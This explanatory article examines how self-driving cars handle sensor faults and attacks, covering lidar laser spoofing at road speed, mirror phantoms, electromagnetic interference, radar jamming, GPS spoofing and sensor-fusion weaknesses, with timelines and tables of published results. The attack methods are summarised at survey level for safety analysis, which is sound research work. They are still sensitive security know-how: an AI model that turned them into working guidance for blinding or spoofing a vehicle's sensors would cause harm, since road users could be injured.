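# Can a self-driving car stay safe when a sensor fails or is attacked, and for how long?

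## How a self-driving car senses the road, and what counts as unsafe

In a self-driving car, a computer steers, accelerates and brakes using measurements from sensors around the body. Such cars now carry passengers in American and Chinese cities with nobody at the wheel. SlashGear's *What Are Those Spinning Domes On Top Of Waymo Cars For?* reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had by its own count driven 271.3 million miles this way by the end of June 2026. The sensors can break or get covered in dirt, and a stranger with the right equipment can blind them or make them produce false data. Whether the car then stays safe, and for how long, depends on how the software handles the bad data and where the car is at the time.

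### What each sensor measures

A camera records light from the scene. It is the only sensor on the car that can read a road sign or tell a red light from a green one. Because its images are flat, it can only estimate depth through geometry, and it is very sensitive to lighting and weather (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*).

Lidar (light detection and ranging) measures distance by timing how long laser pulses take to return. A pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has hit something 30 metres away. Millions of these measurements form a three-dimensional cloud of points. Some units infer the distance from a shift in the light's frequency instead. Lidar works in the dark because it supplies its own light, but rain, snow, fog and dust scatter that light.

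Car radar uses radio waves at roughly 77 to 79 gigahertz. It measures an object's distance and angle, and also how fast the object is approaching or receding, since that motion shifts the frequency of the echo. Darkness does not affect radar, and bad weather affects radio waves much less than it affects light. Ultrasonic sensors time the echo of a sound pulse too high for people to hear. They reach only a few metres, and carmakers use them mostly for parking.

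Two further sensors track the car's own position and motion. A satellite positioning receiver (GPS is the American system) works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. An inertial measurement unit measures acceleration and rate of turn. It needs no outside signal, so it keeps working in a tunnel. But the software has to add up its readings to get a position, so small errors accumulate.

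Manufacturers disagree about how many of these sensors a car needs. Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars on its sixth-generation system, with overlapping views out to 500 metres. Tesla began removing radar in 2021, dropped ultrasonic sensors in 2022 and puts no lidar in its production cars, according to DonanımHaber's Turkish-language report *Elon Musk'tan robotaksi itirafı*. Elon Musk argued in 2025 that lidar and radar can make a car less safe because their data conflict with the cameras'. He has a point, since a car whose sensors disagree needs a rule for choosing between them. But these differences in design also mean that "one compromised sensor" can describe very different losses. If one of Waymo's 13 cameras is blocked, the car still has the neighbouring cameras, the lidars and the radars, whereas low sun in the lenses of a camera-only car degrades the only kind of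 sensing it has for the road ahead.

### From measurement to steering

*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences, describes the software stages that usually turn sensor measurements into driving commands. Perception finds objects in the images, point clouds and radar returns, and sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the surroundings or of the car's position. Localisation estimates the car's position and heading, typically by comparing sensor data with a detailed map, because satellite positioning alone is not precise enough to keep the car in its lane. Tracking links detections over time to estimate each object's position and speed. Prediction extends the objects' paths a few seconds ahead, planning chooses a path and speed for the car, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.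 The cycle then repeats with new measurements.

Any of these stages can stop an error or pass it on. Zhang and colleagues stress that fooling a sensor does not necessarily cause harm, because the error must also get through fusion and every later stage. One trait they grade is continuity, meaning whether an error lasts for a single frame or recurs in every one. Tracking may discard a phantom object that appears once, but a phantom that persists can be given a speed and a predicted path, just as a real car would be.

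In current driverless systems, the stages are less distinct. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network that fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time and feeds a second component, which predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories. A separate onboard layer checks each trajectory, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the check applies physical limits and traffic law. How well this layer protects against bad sensor data is hard to judge, because Waymo says the network's own list of objects makes the check possible, and an object that an attack has deleted from the list might be missing from the check as well. Zhang and colleagues left learned systems of this kind out of their survey, so their account of how errors pass between stages applies to the older modular design.

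### Assistance and driverless operation

How much a bad sensor matters also depends on who is supposed to notice it. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary in this field, sorts automation into levels from 0 to 5 by who performs the driving task and who steps in when the system cannot. At Levels 1 and 2, the car may steer and keep its distance for long stretches, but a person watches the road throughout and must take over when a sensor fails. From Level 3 up, the system performs the whole driving task, though at Level 3 it may still alert a person to take over. A Level 4 system must manage without a person's help within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it is designed to drive in. A Level 5 system would do so anywhere.

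The law follows the same division. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from UNECE, the United Nations body that sets common vehicle rules, covers Level 2 systems and leaves the driver responsible. The car has to monitor the driver's hands or eyes, give warnings, and come to a stop if the driver does not react. UNECE acknowledges that such monitoring cannot directly assess whether the driver is mentally engaged. UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous systems in June 2026, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. These regulations do not cover assisted driving, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*.

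A Level 2 car that loses a camera can sound a chime and rely on the driver to watch the road, but a driverless car needs either other sensors good enough to keep driving or a safe way to stop. TechRadar's *Waymos VD säger att självkörande system med enbart kameror inte räcker* retells an example from Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, in which a branch caught in the windscreen wipers blocked a camera's view and the car drove itself back to its depot with the help of its lidar and radar. The anecdote comes from the company itself, and a blocked lens is among the easier failures to notice.

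### Faults, attacks and four forms of bad input

A sensor fault is an accidental loss or corruption of a sensor's output, caused by a defect, dirt, weather or misalignment. This usage is slightly looser than that of ISO 26262, the safety standard for vehicle electronics. There, a fault is an abnormal condition that may produce an error (a wrong value), which may in turn lead to a failure (a part no longer does its job). Fog is not a fault under ISO 26262, because the sensor is working as built. A second standard, ISO 21448, deals with such performance limits. Possenti and colleagues use "fault" for both abnormal conditions and performance limits, since both corrupt what the car perceives.

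A sensor attack is deliberate interference that makes a sensor report nothing, noise or false data. Spoofing is an attack that makes a sensor accept a counterfeit signal as real.

An accidental sensor failure and an attack can look the same in the data, but a spare sensor protects much better against the first. Suppose each of two sensors is out of action for one hour in 10,000. If the causes are independent, both are out together for only one hour in 100 million. Even accidental failures aren't always independent, since one downpour can degrade camera and lidar at once. The calculation doesn't apply to an attack, because the attacker chooses the sensor, the place and the moment. Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026) argue in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* that extra sensors help against random trouble but not against an attack aimed at a particular sensor the attacker already knows.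 A claim that a car is safe under attack therefore has to hold at the worst moment, within a stated limit on what the attacker can do.

Bad input reaches the software in four forms, and accident or intent can produce any of them.

- Missing: a lens is covered, a lidar drops frames, or a receiver loses the satellites.
- Noisy: real measurements arrive among spurious ones, as when snowflakes return laser pulses or an ageing light detector adds stray points.
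- Late: the data are correct but old. At 20 metres per second, a distance to a parked car that is 0.2 seconds out of date is wrong by 4 metres.
- False but plausible: the data look healthy and are wrong. Radar echoes that bounce off a metal barrier can produce a "ghost" vehicle with no attacker involved. A lidar that a knock has turned by one degree places a car 50 metres ahead almost a metre to one side.

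The last form is the most troublesome because the signal itself can look normal. A stealthy attack exploits this by keeping its false data within the limits that the car's detector accepts.

### Unsafe comes before the crash

An unsafe state is a combination of position, speed and surroundings that breaks a stated safety condition, such as staying in the lane or being able to stop in time. For example, suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a lorry stopped in its lane, with no room to go round. On a dry road, full braking slows the car by about 8 metres per second every second, so it needs 25 metres to stop. If it is still travelling at full speed when it is less than 25 metres from the lorry, it is already unsafe because braking can't prevent a collision, even though its sensors may be working perfectly again.

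A vehicle is in an *inevitable collision state* if every possible future path from that state ends in a collision. Fraichard and Asama introduced the concept for mobile robots, and *A Two-Stage Optimization-based Motion Planner for Safe Urban Driving* (2020) treats avoiding such states as an accepted definition of safety in planning. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) shows how to find the moment in a recorded drive when a collision became unavoidable. The method takes the paths that the surrounding vehicles followed and computes whether any manoeuvre within the limits of tyre grip would still have avoided a collision.

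That works only in hindsight, because a car on the road does not know the other vehicles' future paths and has to make assumptions about them. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) does this by defining danger in terms of the trajectories each vehicle could take within set limits on its braking. No definition makes every crash avoidable, and *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) notes that even perfect sensing cannot guarantee safety among other road users. UN Regulation 157, the 2021 rule for Level 3 systems, also allows for this. It uses two models to identify the scenarios in which the system should be able to prevent an accident, as *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains.

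Control theory defines safety more generally. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) calls a system safe if feedback can keep its trajectory inside a chosen safe set. False measurements make that harder because the controller acts on a wrong estimate of where the system is. Whoever writes the safety condition chooses the set. For UNECE, a risk of imminent collision exists once braking at less than 5 metres per second squared cannot prevent the crash. By that test, the car above is at risk of imminent collision at 40 metres, well before the physical limit of 25.

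### The timeline of an attack

Suppose the same car is 60 metres from the lorry when a removal attack begins, making the car miss an object that is there. With good data, the car would have started braking at 55 metres. Suppose also that the brakes reach full force half a second after the car receives correct information or an alarm triggers full braking.

| Event | Meaning | Time | Distance left |
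|---|---|---|---|
| Attack starts | The sensor begins to deliver bad data | 0 s | 60 m |
| Perception changes | The lorry drops out of the tracked objects | 0.2 s | 56 m |
| Motion changes | The car keeps its speed where it should be braking | 0.25 s | 55 m |
| Alarm | A detector reports the attack | 0.9 s | 42 m |
| Latest response time | Last moment at which a response can begin and still succeed | 1.25 s | 35 m |
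| Safety deadline | Recovery must be complete, here with the brakes at full force | 1.75 s | 25 m |
| Unsafe state | The car can no longer stop short of the lorry | after 1.75 s | under 25 m |

The perception and alarm times are assumptions. The last three rows follow from the car's speed and braking. If the car did not respond, it would hit the lorry at 3 seconds.

The detection delay is the time between the start of the attack and the alarm, which is 0.9 seconds here. If the alarm had come at 1.5 seconds, full braking would have begun 20 metres from the lorry and the car would have hit it at about 9 metres per second. *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (2024) notes that a detector may take some time to establish that an attack is under way, so the data goes bad before the alarm. Delay therefore also harms recovery, because a car that rebuilds its position from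 everything it recorded before the alarm will include some of the false data.

### Why "how long" has no single answer

The tolerable attack duration is the length of the longest attack after which the car can still avoid every unsafe state. In the example, where the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, it is 1.25 seconds, provided the car brakes fully as soon as the lorry reappears in its data. With the same lorry at the same distance, it would be nearly 4.9 seconds at 10 metres per second and about a third of a second at 25 metres per second. On a road slippery enough to halve the braking, the tolerable duration at 20 metres per second would be zero.

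Whether the car stays safe, and for how long, can depend as much on its surroundings as on its speed. If the lane beside the lorry is empty, the car might swerve when it can no longer stop. If the attack makes the car detect an object that isn't there, instead of hiding a real one, the car may brake needlessly and be hit from behind by a driver following too closely.

Safety also depends on how quickly the car responds. If it relies on a person who needs two seconds to look up and brake, it travels 40 metres before the brakes act and another 25 before it stops. It therefore needs 65 metres, but the lorry was 60 metres away when the attack began. *A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) shows the same dependence in a simulated temperature-control system, where attackers compromised all the subsystems at once. With recovery times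 short enough to satisfy the paper's theorem, the average temperature stayed within its safe range. With longer recovery times, a subsystem failed to recover and the temperature fell below the safe limit. The system could also withstand another round of attacks only if it had first returned to an inner region of the set of safe states, so one attack can shorten the time available during the next.

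*A Framework for Checkpointing and Recovery of Hierarchical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) measures the time limit differently. Its maximum tolerable anomaly duration runs from the start of the attack until the error in the system's estimate of its own state reaches a permitted maximum. This limit is easier to compute because it needs no model of the traffic, but somebody still has to set the permitted error. An error of half a metre in the estimated position may be harmless on an empty motorway but too much beside a row of parked cars.

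## Which sensors can fail or be attacked while the car is moving

How quickly an error builds up depends first on which sensor produces it. Driving makes accidental faults more likely because it shakes the mounts, heats the electronics and throws dirt at the lenses. But it makes attacks harder, because the signal has to keep reaching a small sensor whose distance and angle change constantly. Until recently, most demonstrations of lidar attacks used a stationary or slow-moving sensor, so it was reasonable to doubt how well the results applied to traffic. Newer tests have removed much of that doubt for lidar.

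### Accidental faults

Possenti and colleagues group the faults of cameras, lidar and radar into five categories by cause. The table gives examples from four of them.

| Cause | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Damaged lens, dead pixels, wrong colours | Ageing laser or light detector, worn scanning mechanism, dropped frames | Weakening amplifier, dead antenna elements |
| Environment | Glare, low sun, condensation, raindrops, fog | Scattering by fog, rain or snow; mud or ice on the window; light from other lidars | Water or dust on the cover, echoes that arrive by way of other surfaces |
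| Calibration | Position or angle shifts through vibration or heat | Measurements drift with temperature | Antenna points slightly the wrong way |
| Software | Errors in the image processor | Errors in the built-in firmware | Errors in the signal processor |

The fifth category, synergistic faults, covers causes that together produce an effect neither would produce alone. For example, a lidar with an ageing laser might work well in dry air but miss a pedestrian in fog that a new lidar could detect in the same conditions.

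Each fault belongs to the category of its root cause. Heat can therefore appear in two categories, because it causes a hardware fault when it deforms a part and a calibration fault when it slowly shifts the alignment. For a moving car, how long a fault lasts matters as much as its cause. Hardware faults are typically permanent or get worse, so the car has to finish its trip without the sensor's full output, whereas glare may be gone after the next bend. Slow degradation poses a different problem because there is no single moment of failure, as when a lidar loses a little range every month.

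The taxonomy does not cover how often each fault occurs. Public recordings of driving in bad conditions are a poor guide to this because they concentrate on weather and, as Possenti and colleagues point out, underrepresent hardware, calibration and firmware faults. Counting faults in those recordings would make internal sensor failures seem rare. To supply the missing examples, the researchers released 94 software routines that add synthetic faults to recorded data (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar), at four levels of severity. The routines can show how a worn laser affects a point cloud, but they don't measure how common worn lasers are in cars on the road.

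### Cameras

Some camera attacks alter the scene rather than the camera itself. A printed patch or a projected image can make the detection software miss an object, mislabel it or get its position wrong. These patterns can also distort the software's estimates of depth, lane lines and the car's own motion. One variant slows the software so that detections arrive late.

Other attacks use strong light, infrared light or lasers to alter the image the camera records, and in some experiments the software then misread a traffic light. Sound can also distort the image by shaking the parts that stabilise the camera.

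Movement makes patch attacks harder because the pattern is fixed in advance, while the camera's view of it changes with every metre. From far away, the pattern covers only a few pixels. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the literature that such attacks are hard but still possible when the car is moving, provided that the design allows for many different views. Patches that hide an object cause the more dangerous error, and they get the top grade on the paper's scale of continuity, which means their effect is steadier than that of patches that create a phantom object, which get the lowest grade.

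The surroundings also limit these attacks. The projected pattern that slows the software needs darkness, and a doctored road sign may change nothing if the car's map also includes the speed limit. These are judgements about the literature as a whole, and they do not give a maximum speed or distance for the attacks.

### Radar

Attackers can disrupt radar by transmitting radio signals in its frequency band. Jamming masks real echoes with noise, so objects disappear from the radar's output. Spoofing imitates an echo and can give an object a false distance, speed or angle, or make the radar detect an object that does not exist. Specially structured passive tags can have similar effects without transmitting anything.

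Radio signals weaken with distance, which limits the range of all active attacks on radar. An attacker needs a signal strong enough to saturate the receiver to hide an object, and an unbroken series of false echoes to make an object appear to move. These attacks could do considerable harm because automatic emergency braking, blind-spot detection and lane-change assistance all use radar.

The survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) reports that one earlier group confirmed radar spoofing on a Tesla Model S. Another tested five scenarios on a self-driving Lincoln MKZ, including false emergency braking, a false reason to change lanes and interference with cruise control. These experiments showed that car radars accept counterfeit echoes, but they may not have been run at road speed, so they don't show whether the attacks would work in motorway driving.

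### Satellite positioning and inertial sensors

An attacker can spoof a satellite receiver by transmitting counterfeit satellite signals, from which the receiver computes a false position or time. Zhang and colleagues note that the false position reaches the steering only if satellite positioning dominates the fused position estimate. It may not dominate in a car that finds its lane by matching lidar data to a map.

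A false satellite signal can also distort a car's lidar data. A typical lidar takes about a tenth of a second to complete a scan, and at 20 metres per second the car moves 2 metres in that time. The software therefore uses the car's estimated motion to correct the point cloud. If the false signal corrupts that estimate, the correction distorts the cloud, and objects in it can shift or go undetected even though the lidar is working perfectly. Zhang and colleagues rate the attacker's control over this distortion as high.

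Sound at the right pitch can vibrate the tiny mechanical structures inside a car's inertial sensors and cause false readings. Electromagnetic interference can also corrupt the readings. Drones are more vulnerable than cars because a drone may use its inertial sensors hundreds of times a second to stay level. A car is stable on its four wheels and can compare the readings with other sensors, so the error matters mainly when the car relies mostly on one sensor.

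### Laser attacks on lidar at road speed

A lidar has only a limited ability to check where the light it receives came from, so a stronger laser from outside can overwrite its true measurements. A removal attack makes an object's points disappear or turn into noise, while an injection attack adds points where there is nothing.

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eight earlier studies that attacked real lidars with lasers. Only three used a moving target. The fastest vehicle reached 5 km/h, and the longest range was 15 metres, in a test where two vehicles ran side by side. Longer ranges require very precise aim, because at 100 metres an error of one degree misses by 1.7 metres, which is much more than the width of a lidar.

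Their own test reached 60 km/h, with the attack starting from about 110 metres away. A person drove a car with a lidar on its roof along a closed private road towards a pedestrian standing 2 metres to the side of the lane. The team made four runs at each of six speeds between 10 and 60 km/h and recorded the last 70 metres. The table shows the share of frames in which the detection software missed the pedestrian. The attack figures are for 60 km/h, but the study gives only one set of no-attack figures for each lidar and doesn't break them down by speed.

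| Distance to the pedestrian | Ordinary lidar, no attack | Ordinary lidar, attack | Lidar with pulse fingerprinting, no attack | Lidar with pulse fingerprinting, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
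| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

With the ordinary lidar, the attack hid the pedestrian in at least 96% of frames until the car was 20 metres away. Sato and colleagues take 20 metres as the braking distance at 60 km/h, not counting reaction time. If the brakes need half a second to take hold, as in the example of the stopped lorry, the car has to detect the pedestrian from about 28 metres away, where the attack still hid them in nearly every frame. A car that relied on this lidar alone would have detected the pedestrian too late to stop.

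Speed made little difference. Between 20 and 30 metres, the attack succeeded in 97% of frames at 10 km/h and 96% at 60 km/h. However, the samples are small. At 60 km/h a car covers 10 metres in 0.6 seconds, so if the lidar delivers ten frames a second, four runs yield only about 24 frames for each 10-metre range. In that case, 96% means the pedestrian showed up in one frame.

The detection software apparently kept finding the pedestrian unless the attack removed at least 95% of the pedestrian's points. Zhang and colleagues use a similar rule of thumb when they grade attacks. They count an effect as continuous only if the per-frame success rate is at least 90%, and they assume a continuous effect when they describe how a removal attack leads to a collision. The result at 60 km/h meets that threshold down to 20 metres.

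The same team also injected a phantom wall in front of a car travelling at 60 km/h. The wall averaged more than 1,000 false points when it was 20 to 30 metres ahead. The attack worked on an older lidar with a predictable scanning pattern, but many newer models randomise the timing of their pulses, which defeats this kind of injection. A successful injection doesn't have to last as long as a removal attack, because a few frames showing a wall may be enough to trigger hard braking.

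### What the result assumes

The test road was straight and flat, and the height of the lidar was known and constant. The equipment tracked only one lidar, and only from side to side. Sato and colleagues reply that cars reach high speeds mainly on straight, flat roads. That is fair for motorways but less convincing for hilly country roads, where 60 km/h is an ordinary speed. They also point out that a second lidar may not help much. Lidars that scan the same area interfere with each other, so a car with several may have only one covering any given direction. The test did not address whether fusion with cameras and radar would have made up for the lost lidar data.

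Pulse fingerprinting makes a bigger difference. Some newer lidars give their pulses a signature and reject light that lacks it. Manufacturers introduced this so that many lidars could work close together, and the resistance to attack is a by-product. In tests with everything stationary, the older removal method erased at most about 20% of the points from two fingerprinted models. A new method, which requires some knowledge of how the lidar scans, erased 96% from one and all from the other. A third fingerprinted model had such weak checks that the older method was enough.

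On the road at 60 km/h, the new method hid the pedestrian in every frame beyond 40 metres. At closer range, the reported success rates are easy to misread because the software also missed the pedestrian in some frames without an attack. Between 20 and 30 metres, it missed the pedestrian in 50% of frames under attack and 51% without, so the attack had no visible effect. Within 10 metres, the software did better under attack than without, which a small sample could explain.

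The difference between the two lidars can't all be credited to fingerprinting, because the tests used different detection software, and the software paired with the fingerprinted lidar was poor at finding a nearby pedestrian to begin with. Sato and colleagues blame the weaker result at short range mainly on misses by their own equipment, which they expect can be fixed. If they are right, the protection could shrink. Manufacturers could strengthen the signature by adding pulses, but that takes more laser power, which eye safety limits.

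### The test on a car that drove itself

A person was driving in the 60 km/h test, so it measured what the lidar and detection software missed, but not how a self-driving car would have responded. To test the response, Sato and colleagues used a small development vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system, at a much lower speed.

For the removal attack, the vehicle drove at up to 5 km/h towards an inflatable dummy the size of an SUV. It stopped 7 metres short when there was no attack, but under attack it failed to detect the dummy and drove into it. For the injection attack, the vehicle drove at up to 15 km/h, the most the site allowed. It stopped in front of a phantom wall and stayed there until the attack ended.

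One experiment shows that the attack works on the sensor at road speed, and the other shows that a vehicle moving at walking pace acts on the false data. Together they make a strong case, but neither shows a vehicle acting on false data at road speed. The researchers argue that the attack would very likely cause a crash at that speed, which seems right for a car that depends on one ordinary lidar. But the Autoware vehicle found obstacles by grouping nearby lidar points, a much simpler method than the neural networks that current robotaxis use to combine data from several sensors. The researchers acknowledge that companies such as Waymo may have their own countermeasures, and they warned makers of Level 3 and Level 4 cars before publication.

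### Electromagnetic interference with lidar

Lasers are not the only way to disturb a lidar. The circuits inside can act as unintended antennas, and radio-frequency energy that gets into them can change the measurements. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PhantomLiDAR*, tried this on five commercial lidars, a type of product that normally has to pass tests for resistance to such interference. They got four effects:

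- errors of up to 10 centimetres in measured distances
- the loss of some or all points
- false points, more than 16,000 of them on one model
- a complete shutdown

Lidars monitor their own temperature, power supply and motor, and they may switch off when they detect a serious fault, partly because a laser beam that stops moving could injure someone's eyes. An attacker can make a healthy lidar shut down by interfering with one of these monitoring functions. Somebody then has to restart it by hand, so a brief burst of interference could disable that lidar for the rest of the trip.

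When nothing was moving, the interference hid an object from 5 metres away. Jin and colleagues then drove a car with one of the lidars mounted on it at under 10 km/h. When a second car carrying the source of the interference drove close by on a straight road, the detection software missed that car in 87.2% of 500 frames. When the source stood at the roadside and the car with the lidar was turning, the software missed the target in 83.5% of 200 frames. Both results were obtained within about 4 metres, and both are slightly below the 90% that Zhang and colleagues require for a continuous effect.

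The interference needs far less accurate aim than a laser and affects the lidar in almost every direction at once, but its range is much shorter. The team did not test a commercial self-driving car. On present evidence, the interference is a threat at junctions, in queues and in car parks, where strangers get within a few metres of the car.

### Mirrors

A mirror can make a lidar miss a real obstacle or detect a false one, without any electronics. Lidar software calculates positions as if light travels straight out and straight back. If a mirror deflects the beam away from an obstacle, the lidar gets no echo from it and doesn't detect it. If the deflected beam hits something else and returns by way of the mirror, the software adds the two legs to get the distance and places the object that far away in the beam's original direction. With a mirror 10 metres ahead and a wall 6 metres from the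 mirror, a phantom wall appears 16 metres ahead. Glass facades, wet roads and glossy car bodies can unintentionally have the same effect.

Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, tested both effects with a lidar on the roof of an electric car. In the removal trials, a traffic cone stood 4 metres in front of the stationary car. When they placed a mirror between the car and the cone, the cone disappeared from the point cloud at every angle they tried. Autoware's map of the surroundings then showed free road. This is harder to notice than a gap in the data because the lidar still receives plausible echoes, but from the ground.

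In the phantom trials with a driver at the wheel, the car approached at 8 km/h from about 20 metres away, and phantom points appeared consistently. As the phantom became denser, Autoware's detector classified it first as an unknown object, then as a car with 65% confidence, and finally with 74% confidence. When Autoware drove at the same speed, the car stopped for the phantom in every successful trial. Sometimes it stopped well before the turn, and sometimes it braked abruptly because the phantom appeared only a few metres away.

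The collisions in this study happened only in simulation, where a car travelling at over 25 km/h made an emergency stop for a phantom and was hit by the vehicle behind. That vehicle used simple rules for keeping its distance, so the outcome depends partly on how those rules were written. The physical trials showed that a real car running a complete driving system will brake for a reflection.

### False positions from lidar

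Many self-driving cars also use lidar to estimate their position. The software slides and turns the current point cloud until it fits a stored map or the previous scans, and the best fit gives the car's position. False or missing points can therefore shift this estimate even if the car still detects every obstacle.

*SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) measured this on a wheeled robot with a car-type lidar, using a laser up to 50 metres away. It tested three widely used localisation programs.

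| Localisation program | Position error, removal attack | Position error, injection attack |
|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.4 m | 4.8 m |
| A-LOAM | 6.1 m | 4.1 m |
| hdl_localization | 4.2 m | 2.8 m |

Removal caused errors of at least 4.2 metres in all three programs. Injection caused smaller errors, although it had worked better in most of the simulations. The team thinks this is because the real equipment could alter only 8 to 10 of the lidar's 32 layers. Even the smallest error in the table is large for driving, since a deviation of 0.29 metres is enough to touch the lane line on a local road, and 0.74 metres is enough on a motorway.

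These are errors in the estimated position, so they do not mean that a car left its lane by 4 metres. Nagata and colleagues compared each estimate with the nearest point on the undisturbed path. That comparison barely registers errors along the route, which suggests that most of the measured error was sideways. The robot used lidar alone, without inertial sensors or satellite positioning, and the team suggests combining lidar with inertial sensors as a possible defence. The study also assumes a vehicle on a fixed, known route, such as an automated bus, and does not state the robot's speed.

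The effect of an attack on lidar positioning depended strongly on location. Among buildings, the lidar detects useful shapes on all sides, and those the attack leaves undisturbed are enough to keep the position estimate steady. In open areas, the few useful shapes tend to lie in one direction, so an attack can affect most of them at once. In simulation, attacks from random places caused average errors of about 1 metre, compared with 11 to 14 metres for attacks from the most vulnerable places. An operator could use the same analysis to find the stretches of a route where the car should not rely on lidar for its position.

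### Speeds and distances compared

The table sorts the lidar tests by how the vehicle was moving. Distances are from the lidar to the mirror or other source of interference. None of the physical tests attacked a car while software was driving it at road speed.

| Conditions | Test | Top speed | Longest distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | Interference, Jin and colleagues | 0 | 5 m | Object hidden |
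| Stationary | Mirror, Yahia and colleagues | 0 | Under 4 m | Traffic cone hidden |
| Slow, human driver | Interference, Jin and colleagues | Under 10 km/h | About 4 m | Target hidden in 83.5% to 87.2% of frames |
| Slow, human driver | Mirror, Yahia and colleagues | 8 km/h | About 20 m at the start | Phantom object detected |
| Slow, Autoware driving | Mirror, Yahia and colleagues | 8 km/h | – | Car stopped for a phantom |
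| Slow, Autoware driving | Laser removal, Sato and colleagues | 5 km/h | 40 m at the start | Vehicle hit a dummy car |
| Slow, Autoware driving | Laser injection, Sato and colleagues | 15 km/h | 40 m at the start | Vehicle stopped for a phantom wall |
| Robot, speed not stated | Laser, Nagata and colleagues | – | 50 m | Position wrong by 2.8 to 8.4 m |
| Road speed, human driver | Laser removal, ordinary lidar, Sato and colleagues | 60 km/h | 110 m | Pedestrian hidden in at least 96% of frames down to 20 m |
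| Road speed, human driver | Laser removal, fingerprinted lidar, Sato and colleagues | 60 km/h | 110 m | Pedestrian hidden in all frames beyond 40 m, no visible effect at 20 to 30 m |
| Road speed, human driver | Laser injection, older lidar, Sato and colleagues | 60 km/h | – | Over 1,000 false points at 20 to 30 m |
| Simulation | Mirror, Yahia and colleagues | Over 25 km/h | 7 m | Emergency stop and rear-end collision |
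| Simulation | Laser, Nagata and colleagues | – | – | Position wrong by 11 to 14 m on average at the most vulnerable places |

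## What the car can still perceive when one sensor is missing, wrong or late

In the 60 km/h test, a laser hid the pedestrian from the lidar, but a camera on the same car would still have had a clear view. That view might have helped, depending on how the software combines data from the two sensors and what it does when the data conflict.

### Early, middle and late fusion

If a pedestrian is standing 40 metres ahead at dusk, the camera might record a dim patch of pixels and the lidar a small cluster of points. In *Sensor Fusion Desynchronization Attacks* (2025), Finkenzeller, Roberts and colleagues sort fusion methods by the stage at which these two records are combined.

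Early fusion combines the sensors' data while it is still almost raw. The software converts the data to a compatible form, and a single network searches all of it at once. A dim patch in one sensor's data and a small cluster in another's can then support each other, even if neither would count as a detection by itself. Early fusion needs a great deal of memory and computing time.

In middle fusion, which Finkenzeller and colleagues call deep fusion, each sensor has its own network, called an encoder, which reduces the data to features. Features are sets of numbers that describe what seems to be at each location. The software then merges the features, often on a grid of the ground seen from above, and further layers find the objects. Waymo's system appears to work roughly like this. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said in August 2026 that each type of sensor has its own encoder and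 that the results fuse into a single view, according to Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla's camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026).

Late fusion runs a complete detector on each sensor's data and compares the two lists of objects. Engineers can inspect the lists and replace one detector without changing the other. But if the evidence for an object in one sensor's data is too weak, that sensor's detector leaves the object off its list, and the fusion step never receives the evidence.

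Some systems use the sensors in sequence instead. A camera detector marks where it finds a pedestrian, and the software searches only the lidar points in that area. This saves computing time, but if the camera misses the pedestrian, the software never examines the lidar points that would have revealed them.

### Losing a sensor altogether

A good fusion system can fail badly when it loses an input. Suppose the lidar's distance estimates are typically wrong by 1 metre and the camera's by 3 metres. If the errors are independent, the most accurate fixed weighting is 0.9 for the lidar and 0.1 for the camera. When a pedestrian is 40 metres away and the lidar measures 40 metres and the camera 43, the weighted average is 40.3 metres. If the lidar then fails and the software treats its blank output as zero, the average drops to 4.3 metres, and the car brakes hard for somebody who is nearly ten times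 as far away. A system with only the camera would have estimated 43 metres, which is close enough to be usable.

Training can make a neural network depend on one sensor, even though the network has no single weight for that sensor. If the lidar supplied accurate distances in every training example, the network may have learned little about judging distance from images. Its later layers have also never received a blank lidar input, so nobody can be sure how they will respond to one. A camera-only network had to learn to judge distance from perspective, apparent size and motion. A network trained with every sensor can therefore do worse after losing one than a network built for the remaining sensors.

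Developers can reduce this dependence by blanking out one sensor at random during training, so that the network learns to work with the others. They can also train a separate network for each likely loss and switch to it when a sensor signals a failure, or have the system give less weight to a sensor whose data look poor. With the first method, a single network has to learn several tasks, which may make it less accurate when all the sensors work. The second needs a reliable failure signal. None of these methods deals fully with false data that look normal, because training a network to work without lidar doesn't teach it to ignore a lidar that seems to be working.

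Possenti and colleagues list several fusion designs meant to withstand degraded or failed sensors, and point out that a design can mask a fault without identifying the faulty sensor. The car may then keep driving smoothly with no backup left, and the next fault could leave it unable to perceive its surroundings.

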